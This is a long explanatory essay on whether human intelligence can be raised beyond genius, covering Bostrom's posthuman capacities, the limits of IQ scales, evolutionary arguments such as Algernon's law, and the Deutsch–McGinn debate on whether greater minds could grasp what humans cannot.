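# Cognitive enhancement beyond human genius: whether intelligence can keep growing, and what would follow

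## What does it mean to raise a mind beyond human genius?

Cognitive enhancement means raising a mental capacity above what a person would otherwise have, by any means from schooling and drugs to gene editing. Most research on it concerns modest gains, such as a few points on a test. A smaller literature makes the much larger claim that human minds could surpass the best minds in history and then keep growing. The most compact version of that claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008, revised 2020), a letter to present-day humans from a being who might be their future self. The being urges them to transform themselves by securing life, expanding cognition and elevating well-being.

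Bostrom begins the passage on cognition with the brain's "special faculties", which include music, humour, mathematics, spirituality, eroticism, art, nurturing, narration and gossip. He compares them to wines and encourages the reader to enlarge the collection, because "the mind's cellars have no ceilings". He then asks which faculties might be missing altogether, as music would be for a species without the ears for it. His central demand is that the reader's brain "must grow beyond the bounds of any genius of humankind", in both general intelligence and the special faculties, so that people can learn, remember and understand more, and can take in their own happiness. He calls mind "a means", because the journey to a better life will fail without insight, and "also an end", because Utopia will exist in awareness or nowhere.

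These claims can be true or false independently. General intelligence might have room to grow while musical understanding has almost none, or the other way round. There may or may not be faculties that no human has. If intelligence had a limit one or two steps above Einstein, the line about ceilings would be false, but the line about genius could still be true. The line about ceilings could also mean only that the limit is very far above us. This weaker reading fits the rest of the letter better, since Bostrom elsewhere accepts the heat death of the universe as a final limit on life. Someone could also accept every claim about what is possible and still deny that a larger mind is worth having for its own sake.

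### Posthuman capacities

In a companion paper, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) lists three "general central capacities": healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the capacities to understand and appreciate music, humour and mathematics. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning that its healthspan, cognition or emotion goes far beyond the highest level anyone alive today could reach without new technology.

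A capacity is posthuman here only if it exceeds the human maximum. A treatment that raised someone from average ability to Einstein's level would be an enormous gain but would not meet this standard. Someone with ordinary reasoning could meet it by understanding music far better than any composer ever has. Bostrom's illustration starts within the human range and later moves beyond it. At first the enhanced person concentrates better, notices connections and gets more out of Proust and *Nature*, as some humans already can. At 170, the same person listens to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and speaks a language for thoughts that unaugmented people cannot have.

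The illustration is not evidence that any of this can happen, and Bostrom does not present it as evidence. He sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels: that it is impossible, that it is too risky or costly, that it would harm society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, and that humans could not benefit from becoming posthuman even if those lives were good. His paper answers only the last two.

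### General intelligence and IQ

"General intelligence" has a technical meaning in psychology. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every battery of mental tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and visual puzzles all correlate positively. Spearman proposed a common factor behind them, which he labelled *g*. In its simplest form his model splits a person's standardised score on a test *j* into two parts:

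score on test *j* = (λ*j* × *g*) + *s**j*

Here *g* is the person's standing on the common factor, λ*j* is the test's "loading", or how strongly performance on it depends on *g*, and *s**j* is whatever is particular to that test. If the particular parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* corresponds to one property of brains or only summarises many overlapping abilities. On both views, *g* is a statistic about how people differ from each other, and it is compatible with special faculties that depend partly on *g* and partly on something of their own.

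An IQ score estimates a person's standing on *g*. To produce one, a test publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, typically a couple of thousand people of various ages. A tester then finds what share of the person's age group scores lower and converts that share into a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84 per cent of their age group stands one standard deviation above the mean and so has an IQ of 115. The curve thins out very quickly:

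| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Rarity on a normal curve | Expected number among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

Even among the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived, the odds are against a single one at seven standard deviations.

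Nobody has observed the lower rows of this table. A norming sample of 2,000 contains about three people above 145 and most likely nobody above 160, which is roughly where the main adult tests stop. Any higher figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. Far higher scores also lack a clear meaning. An IQ of 250 would be the rank of one person in about 10²³, and no such population will ever exist. If two enhanced people both outscored everyone else alive, they would hold the same rank against the rest of humanity, even if one were far more able than the other. Harder questions could separate them, but the result would no longer be an IQ in the ordinary sense.

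The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), ran into both limits of the IQ scale. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) pointed to a chart of adult IQs that showed few people above 150 and none above 200, and concluded that human intellect is as bounded as human muscle. The conclusion does not follow, because on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion. A population of a few billion would show the same gap wherever the true limits of intellect lay. Ashby also imagined a device that would multiply intelligence as engines multiply strength. A workman who controls a thousand horsepower has about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, so a thinker with an amplifier of the same ratio would have an IQ "of a million". This works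 well as a joke but fails as a measurement, because IQ has no true zero and so cannot be multiplied. A person at 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person at 100.

A claim about intelligence beyond the human range therefore has to be a claim about performance, that is, about which problems a mind can solve, how fast, and with what help. The help matters. Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity* that someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test of the time. Yet few people would have said that the workstation made its user a greater genius than Newton.

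### How much more, and of what kind

IQ is still useful for measuring changes within the human range, and proponents of enhancement use it that way. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes online as tsvibt, distinguishes weak from strong amplification. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he gives eliminating lead poisoning as an example of weak amplification. He thinks it should be a priority but would hardly raise humanity's maximum intelligence. When a commenter on his later essay *New cause area* (2026) objected that removing lead raises IQ for less than a dollar per point, he replied that the same lead can be removed only once.

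His account of strong amplification has shifted. In the *Overview* he set the goal of having many people seven standard deviations above the mean, because he thought the philosophical problems raised by advanced AI were beyond everyone now alive. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) he asks readers to imagine a gain of "30 or 50 IQ points", enough to take an average person to genius or a genius to world-class genius. Defining strong amplification as a gain of 30 to 50 points or more is more useful, because it specifies the size of the gain and leaves the end point open. A gain of fifty points would take a person from 100 to 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches unaided. It would take another person from 160 to 210, though IQ scores may not be meaningful that high. Strong amplification could therefore transform a society by making rare ability common, even if it produced no posthuman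 minds.

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking rather than by money or stamina, and he includes wisdom, taste, creativity and political judgement. But a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, so in practice he uses IQ as the target. He concedes that this could distort the result. The measurement problem is worse for the special faculties in Bostrom's letter, since humour and narration have no accepted scale even within the human range.

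A gain can also be in speed or in quality. Two reference entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, summarise this distinction from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. In *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made the same distinction in 1993, calling the two kinds weak and strong superhumanity. (A mind running a million times faster than ours, which would live through almost two years in each of our minutes, counts as weakly superhuman. This sense of "weak" is unrelated to weak amplification.) To show that speed might not be enough, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand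 years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The example is persuasive about dogs, but the gap between humans and some greater mind may not be like the gap between dogs and humans, because people have language, writing and mathematics, and a slow thinker with those tools can sometimes work out patiently what a quicker one sees at once.

### From Haldane to the present revival

The hope of making people cleverer is older than the computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) traces one modern form of it to the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in 1923 that control over human genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Governments were already pursuing coercive eugenics. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazi programme ended in the murder of millions.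 After the war, eugenics was in disgrace, and many optimists moved their hopes to space travel, medicine and computers.

Ashby's amplifier belongs to that period. He held that intelligence is fundamentally selection. Any random process will produce plenty of ideas, and the achievement of a genius is to pick out the right ones. He argued that selection can be amplified in two stages, much as a stoker who shovels coal releases far more energy than he uses. For example, a man who chooses between the only two plumbers he knows makes a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer could specify what counts as a solution and leave a machine to reject random possibilities until one fits. Ashby's Homeostat, a device of four interacting boxes, worked this way, trying settings from a stock of about 300,000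 random combinations until its needles came to rest at the centre. However, the scheme amplifies only the search, so someone must still know what a solution would look like, and the mind of the person asking does not change.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. In a later chapter, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he distinguished faster comprehension from better comprehension, which is close to the later contrast between speed and quality.

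In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and added that such a machine could design still better ones. Vinge took up Good's idea in 1993 but named biology and close links between humans and computers as other routes to superhuman intelligence. He suspected that what he called Intelligence Amplification would be easier than AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped it would be clearly safer, but decided he could not claim that, because enhanced individuals might form a "sinister elite" and people have competitive instincts that evolved over millions of years. In his essays of the following decade, Bostrom asked whether a posthuman life would be good for the person who lived it.

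Interest revived after 2023 among people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. In December 2023, a long post on gene editing in adult brains drew 168 comments, according to the *Intelligence Amplification* page on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen credits part of his confidence to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky hopes that much smarter humans could solve the alignment problem of making powerful AI systems pursue what people want. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI danger, makes the same case. It puts the needed improvement at "one or two steps beyond Einstein" and argues that humans, unlike machines, already share basic motives and values with one another, an inheritance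 that had worried Vinge.

The revived idea is still associated with eugenics. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen proposed that effective altruists fund reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. One commenter replied that reopening the subject harms the movement's work in poorer countries and drives people away from the movement. Another warned that inventors can't control how societies use a technology once it exists. Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes eugenics and wants the technology to be available to all parents without being forced on any.

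Another objection was that a child born today with an enhanced genome would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years, and AI may arrive before then. Benson-Tilsen replied that nobody should be very confident of such short timelines, and that bringing enhancement forward from fifty years away to forty might still lower the risk of extinction by roughly a percentage point. The critic who had raised the objection was only partly convinced, because the reply works only if AI arrives late enough for enhanced people to matter.

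## Has evolution left the human brain far below what is possible?

Human intelligence evolved recently. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the past three million years, the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and the oldest writing is little more than 5,000 years old. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. If intelligence rises slowly in a lineage and civilisation begins soon after the lineage passes a threshold, the people who build cities and then computers will have almost the same brains as the people who first crossed it, because culture changes much faster than genes.

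A weakness of this argument is that human skulls reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed or built a city. Something other than brains, such as denser populations or a steadier climate, may have determined when civilisation began. Skulls may also have stopped growing because selection had already reached a limit. Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed for technology, the maximum could be only a little higher. It would be a coincidence if we were the cleverest creatures that biology allows, but this history doesn't show how much cleverer a creature could be.

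### The physical limits of the brain

The brain makes up only about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses nearly 20 per cent of its oxygen, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. An adult body at rest gives off around 100 watts, so the brain runs on about 20 watts. Most neurons can fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Neurons in the cortex average closer to one firing a second, because each firing uses energy.

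Signals in the brain are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, and many fibres in the cortex carry them at less than a tenth of that speed. A signal therefore takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and often more than 15 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers the same distance in under a billionth of a second.

None of these figures measures intelligence, and the brain makes up for slow parts by running billions of them at once. Still, human thought runs far below the speeds that physics allows. A brain made of cells cannot close much of that gap, since no change in diet or genes will make a nerve fibre carry signals at the speed of light. The figures are therefore better evidence that minds in general could improve than that human brains could.

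### Algernon's law

If greater intelligence were useful and had few biological drawbacks, natural selection should have produced it already. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, stated this objection as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky compared the rule to Murphy's law, which has exceptions but is dangerous for engineers to ignore, and thought that people could get around it deliberately but not by accident. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) softened the wording to "probably a net evolutionary disadvantage".

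Benson-Tilsen gives a more careful version in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. It applies only to changes that human evolution could have made but did not. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Mutations could have produced the change, without harmful steps on the way.
2. The change had enough time to spread.
3. Greater intelligence, other things being equal, left people with more surviving descendants.
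4. The change is nevertheless rare or absent today.

If all four are true, the change must also have a drawback that at least cancels its benefit. That drawback would have reduced the number of descendants people left under the conditions in which our ancestors lived. It need not harm health or happiness, and it may no longer exist.

Early critics attacked the first two premises. Clark (1996) replied in *Algernon's Law?* that evolution has not produced every good design, since it never produced the wheel. The cryptographer Hal Finney (2002) pointed out that humans have had only about a million years, or perhaps 50,000 generations, to evolve away from the apes. Bacteria that divide every hour reach that many generations in about six years.

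A rough calculation supports Finney. Each child is born with about 65 new single-letter mutations, and about nine billion such changes are possible in the human genome. Geneticists often model our ancestors as a breeding population of about 10,000. Over 50,000 generations, such a population would have produced each possible change three or four times. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear because their first carriers happen to leave few children. Each time a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* appears, it escapes this loss with a probability of about 2*s*. A particular mutation worth 1 per cent would therefore have had about a 7 per cent chance of ever spreading through the population, and one worth 10 per cent a roughly even chance.

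Evolution has therefore missed many simple options. But thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, so when one useful mutation failed to spread, another with a similar effect may have spread instead. Algernon's law is most reliable for changes that evolution could have made in many ways, such as a slightly larger brain, and least reliable for changes that depend on one rare mutation.

### Three answers to the objection

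Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the objection into a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why humans have not already evolved it. If nobody can think of an explanation, the enhancement may have a hidden drawback and deserves extra caution. A good explanation removes that worry, though the enhancement could still fail for ordinary medical reasons. They group the good explanations into three types: changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

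Trade-offs change when people gain new resources or face new demands. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent of the baby's energy, in competition with the mother's needs. For a forager, a brain that used more energy meant more time searching for food and a greater risk of starving. In a rich country, the extra food is easy to get. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 410 kilocalories a day, so one that used a tenth more would need less than half a banana extra. Birth also limited brain size, because hips suited to walking upright leave a narrow birth canal, but Caesarean sections have loosened that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that a treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or slightly prolonged it in infancy, would pass their test.

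Enlarging the brain might not achieve much, however. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and a larger analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015 put it at 0.24. At 0.24, a brain one standard deviation larger than average (roughly a tenth more volume) goes with only 3.6 extra IQ points. Even if size caused all of that difference, gaining 30 points would require a brain more than eight standard deviations larger than average.

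New demands on the brain may leave more room for improvement. On the savannah, it was useful to notice movement at the edge of vision, and there was little use for shutting everything else out. Office work reverses those priorities, so a drug that improved concentration but reduced wider awareness could be worth taking now. Reading and advanced arithmetic are also new demands. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve literacy and formal mathematics, because there has been little selection for either skill in particular. If they are right, Algernon's law limits some special faculties much less than it limits general intelligence. Selection has acted on general learning ability for as long as there have been humans, but it has had almost no opportunity to trade some of our sense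 of smell or direction for greater ability in algebra.

Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, do not pass the test this way. They free hours that our ancestors spent saving energy, but sleep also has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and cutting it short may disrupt those.

Value discordance means that evolution's results differ from our goals, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants and people care about much else. For example, Bostrom and Sandberg note that someone might want more mathematical ability for its usefulness or for the beauty of mathematics, even if it meant having fewer children. This argument could be used to justify almost any change, so they require the proposer to give a plausible account of how the change would reduce fitness, and then to judge that effect acceptable. A vague appeal to different values is not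 enough, because the unidentified drawback could be a serious illness. In the later paper, Bostrom and colleagues mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Few people would accept that trade-off merely because their values differ from those of natural selection.

Evolutionary restrictions are cases where evolution could not have produced the improvement, or has not had time to. For example, no animal could evolve a silicon chip to assist its neurons, because cells cannot make one. But Bostrom and Sandberg point out that if evolution could have reached the same result by other means, the inability to make a chip does not explain why we lack the ability. This applies to a chip that only improved memory, since selection could presumably have improved memory with ordinary neurons.

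Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would be an improvement. An engineer can make several changes at once and avoid the harmful intermediate stages. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss a disputed case involving genes for Gaucher's disease, a disorder of fat storage. Two copies of a faulty gene cause the disease, and the hypothesis is that a single copy improves cognition. Natural selection could never give everyone exactly one copy, because some children of two carriers inherit two. Proponents used the hypothesis to explain test scores among Ashkenazi Jews, citing indirect evidence such as patients' occupations. Bostrom and Sandberg treat it as a prediction that still needs testing in carriers, and many geneticists attribute the frequency of the disease to chance in a small founding population.

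Sometimes a good mutation has not finished spreading, and copying it into people who lack it might enhance them. If the ratio of gene copies with the mutation to copies without it grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation, the mutation needs about 9.2/*s* generations to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of them, since 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. Bostrom and Sandberg give 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, for an advantage of 0.1 per cent, and 92 generations for 10 per cent. (They call the mutation recessive, but the arithmetic fits one that helps in a single copy. A recessive one would take far longer.) They point to reports of recent selection on genes involved in brain development, with new variants dating from about 37,000 and 5,800 years ago. When researchers later compared people with and without these two variants, they found no difference in intelligence, so recent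 selection on a gene active in the brain does not show that it makes anyone cleverer.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have criticised the whole approach for assuming that evolution optimises more than it does. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes their test stricter, so a proposal that passes should inspire more confidence. The reply works for proposals that pass, but a test that is too strict would also lead people to give up safe and useful treatments.

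### Trade-offs between abilities

Attention provides the clearest case in which more is not better. Anyone working on a problem must decide how long to pursue one idea before trying another. Suppose that an idea yields a total benefit *F*(*t*) after *t* minutes, with diminishing returns, and that switching to a new one takes *T* minutes. The average benefit per minute is then

*F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*)

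which rises at first, reaches a peak and falls. If *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/10) and switching takes five minutes, the best time to give up on an idea is after about 8.6 minutes. A person who spent half an hour on each idea would do about a third worse, and so would one who gave up after little more than two minutes. A drug that makes people persist for longer will therefore help the easily distracted and harm those who already persist long enough.

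Experiments with stimulants fit this pattern. In a trial that Randall, Shneerson and File published in 2005, modafinil improved performance only among volunteers with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues reported in 2009 that amphetamine helped weaker performers find the word that links three others but hampered stronger ones. Both results could have more ordinary explanations. High scorers have less room to improve on an easy test, and people who do unusually well on one occasion tend to do less well on the next. More importantly, making a mind more or less persistent does not change how much it can do in a given time. If someone got more out of every minute of thought, the whole curve would rise, including its peak. The trade-off would remain, because time would still be limited, but it would not limit intelligence.

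Other trade-offs are between different abilities. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces, because he remembered each change of expression as something new. This suggests that forgetting helps people generalise, but it is only one case, and his memory was unusual in kind as well as in capacity. Psychologists have also found that people with a large working memory, which holds information in use, are less likely to notice their own name in speech they have been told to ignore, though this is hardly a disadvantage when the task is to ignore the speech.

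A simple model shows when such trade-offs should matter. Suppose a fixed amount of brain tissue serves two abilities, each with diminishing returns. At the best division, a little extra tissue would add the same benefit to either ability. Moving a small amount from one to the other therefore reduces overall performance very little, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the amount moved, so a shift ten times as large causes about a hundred times the loss. Reallocating tissue could thus enhance one ability modestly with almost no overall loss, while enhancing it greatly could severely damage overall performance. The loss may be avoided if the environment starts to reward the abilities differently, which changes the best division, or if the amount of tissue grows or each piece of it works better.

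People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and these positive correlations are the basis of *g*. If trade-offs explained most of the differences between people, the correlations should tend to be negative. Part of the reason they are positive may be that everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, which selection removes only slowly, and people who carry fewer do better at most things. Removing such mutations could raise intelligence with no corresponding loss. But positive correlations do not prove that trade-offs are absent. Rich people tend to have both larger houses and better cars, even though money spent on a house cannot also be spent on a car. In the same way, differences in overall resources can hide a trade-off that would appear once a person had reached the limit of those resources, and a mind beyond human genius would be much closer to that limit.

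### High ability and mental illness

Illness would be a worse side effect of enhancement than a need for extra calories, because it would affect the enhanced person in any environment. Some evolutionary evidence suggests that higher intelligence may carry this risk. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* estimated when variants associated with various human traits first appeared. Those linked to cognition date from about 680,000 years ago on average, and those linked to psychiatric disorders from about 475,000. This order fits the idea that cognitive advances left the brain more vulnerable, but timing alone is weak evidence for it. Selection tends to eliminate harmful variants, so the ones still in circulation should be younger than average whether or not they are related to intelligence.

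Studies of living people mostly point in the other direction. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* covered a total population of men and found that the risk of a mental disorder diagnosis in primary care fell steadily as cognitive ability rose, with no increase among men of extremely high ability. The pattern also appeared between brothers, which makes family background an unlikely explanation. The association was not strong for bipolar disorder and mania, so high ability may offer little protection against them.

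In the general population, a lower childhood IQ goes with more suicide attempts, but some groups are exceptions. An Italian study, *Suicidal risk and psychopathological profiles in adolescents with neurodevelopmental disorders*, found higher IQs among the adolescents at risk of suicide than among the rest. Intelligence might make such teenagers more aware of their difficulties. Or bright teenagers may reach a clinic only when their problems are severe, in which case the pattern would result from how the sample was selected.

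On this evidence, raising an average person to a high but familiar level of ability would probably not cause mental illness. But these studies compare people whose ability arose naturally, and a drug or an edited gene might raise ability by a different mechanism with its own side effects, as in the Doogie mice. Even a study of every man in a country of ten million would include only about 150 with an IQ above 160, too few to reveal a modest rise in risk. There is no evidence about minds beyond the human range.

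### Which costs would remain today

The need for food may once have been the decisive limit on brain size. According to the expensive tissue hypothesis, primates could evolve larger brains only if their guts, which also use a lot of energy, became smaller. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, describes a broader version in which animals support a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less for other tissues, growth or reproduction. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that support for such theories varies and that the debate continues. The outcome matters little for enhancement, because a reliable food supply removes this limit under either version.

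A brain that did more of its growing after birth would be less limited by the narrow birth canal, but for our ancestors a longer period of helplessness meant more chances to die. Most children in rich countries now survive childhood, but if it were longer, parents would still have to care for their children for more years, and the children would wait longer for an adult life.

Wiring is a harder problem. If each neuron stayed connected to the same share of the others, a brain with twice as many neurons would need four times as many connections, and many would have to be longer. Faster signals also need more space. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the cross-section. Benson-Tilsen notes that white matter, which consists mainly of such fibres, fills about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half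 of a human's.

Brains save energy and space by relying mostly on short connections, with a few long-range hubs that use more of both. *From developmental divergence to degenerative vulnerability*, which compares autism with Alzheimer's disease, describes these hubs as disproportionately vulnerable to disrupted development and to degeneration in old age. If that is right, a brain with more long-range connections might think better but also have more that could go wrong. Plentiful food would supply the energy the hubs use, but it would not shorten the distances or free space in the skull. Better-placed connections or healthier cells could still improve a brain of the present size. Beyond that, wiring is probably the firmest limit on a biological mind. A whole brain emulation would avoid this limit because a computer model of a brain does not have to fit inside a head.

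## Could a greater mind grasp what humans never could?

A mind not limited by the size of the skull might only reach human conclusions sooner, or it might understand things that no human could. Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence assumes that the second is possible. The British physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, disagrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, some minds can be faster or remember more than others, but none can understand something that humans are incapable of understanding.

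### The universal explainer argument

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may lie beyond our brains, as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply reproduced in the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch asks what our brains are supposed to lack. If they lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, he thinks Rees is really claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

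In 1936 Alan Turing described machines that read and write symbols on a tape, and proved that a single one of them, given the right program and enough tape, can do whatever any of the others can. Ordinary computers can do the same within the limits of their memory, and so can a patient person with a rulebook and enough paper. In 1985 Deutsch argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy, and an ordinary computer can do the same work much more slowly. Since a greater mind would be a physical system, a person with unlimited paper and time could in principle work through every step of its thinking.

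Simulating a mind is different from understanding what it understands, and Deutsch treats the ability to explain as a further kind of universality, which humans reached in a single jump. The record of science lends this some support, because people whose brains evolved among foragers have since explained starlight and atoms. But that record includes only the questions people have managed to ask. One participant in the thread pointed out that if humans cannot think of something, no human ever will, and the most we could notice is our own confusion.

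Differences in ability between people are difficult to explain under the theory. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch about adults who cannot manage tasks as simple as reading a driver's licence, and who seem unlikely ever to explain quantum computing. Deutsch accepted that brain damage can limit a person's hardware, but said that if the problem affects 24 per cent of the population, the cause is definitely software, meaning roughly the ideas and habits a mind has picked up. That claim is hard to reconcile with the thousands of genetic variants that affect intelligence. Genes could act partly through software, for instance by making some children fonder of books, but it would be surprising if all the variants worked that way.

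### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are closed to electrons. McGinn suggested that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and neurons only through the senses, so we never observe the link between them. McGinn argued that we can't infer the link either, because any concept we invent to explain what the senses detect will concern more physical things of the same sort.

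The last step is weak, since physicists have used mathematics to reach concepts, such as curved spacetime, that are very unlike anything the senses detect. But McGinn's position does answer Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because McGinn thought the missing link was an ordinary natural property that a differently built mind might find unremarkable. The world could be fully explicable even if humans could not understand every explanation.

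In a more general version, the linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are outside our abilities. A rat can learn many mazes, but no amount of training will teach it one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that children learn language quickly because their brains consider only certain kinds of grammar. If we have an ability to form scientific theories, the structure that makes it possible should likewise limit which theories we can form.

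Deutsch's best reply is that humans can build concepts they did not inherit. Nobody is born with the idea of a prime number, yet any teenager can learn it, write it down and use it to build further ideas, so a rat is a poor model of a human. But being able to keep building new concepts doesn't mean that people can reach every concept.

### Following every step without understanding

Suppose someone had a complete description of a greater mind's brain and used it to calculate the mind's thinking by hand. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary enormously, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a common middle figure. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce a single second of human thought, and longer for a greater mind. Even after doing every calculation correctly, the person would have no idea what the calculations were about.

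The philosopher John Searle used a similar case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering incoming Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, while his critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Both sides accept that the man himself does not, and this alone is a problem for Deutsch's argument.

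Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A participant in the forum thread answered that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them further. The participant imagined being a small child again and following instructions for applying group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to semiconductors. The child could carry out every step but would not know why, could not work out the result again after forgetting it, and might not even notice the loss.

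To understand something long and complicated, a person has to break it into very small pieces that they can think about one at a time. In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of interacting variables that couldn't be considered separately. Accuracy fell as the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. Experts get round this limit by compressing a whole body of knowledge into a single idea, as physicists do with energy. Deutsch's argument requires that every explanation can be compressed this way until a human can understand it, but nobody has shown that this is possible.

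Logic provides a precise example of how much the right concept can matter. In 1987 George Boolos described a conclusion that follows from a few short premises about a very fast-growing function. First-order logic allows reasoning only about individual things, and in a standard version of it the shortest proof contains more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Second-order logic also allows reasoning about the properties of those things, which shortens the proof to about a page. A reasoner without the concept of a property could not finish the proof even if it became a trillion times faster.

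Boolos's example illustrates well how quality of mind could mean having better concepts, which can achieve more than any realistic increase in speed. It also shows why computability in principle settles so little, since both proofs exist but only one is usable. But humans already have the concept that Boolos needed. His example shows that such gaps between minds are possible, but leaves open whether one exists between us and any other mind.

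### Faculties we might not know we lack

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supports the idea that minds can differ in quality by pointing to people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia have normal hearing and often high intelligence, but cannot recognise a familiar tune without its words or tell when a note is wrong. More general intelligence would not give them an ear for music, because music seems to depend on its own brain circuits. If some ordinary human abilities need special circuits, there may be other abilities that need circuits no human has.

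People could be universal explainers, as Deutsch's theory holds, and still lack whole faculties. Someone with amusia, for example, could learn acoustics, harmony and the neuroscience of why a change of key moves listeners, and could explain all of it correctly without ever hearing what the listeners hear.

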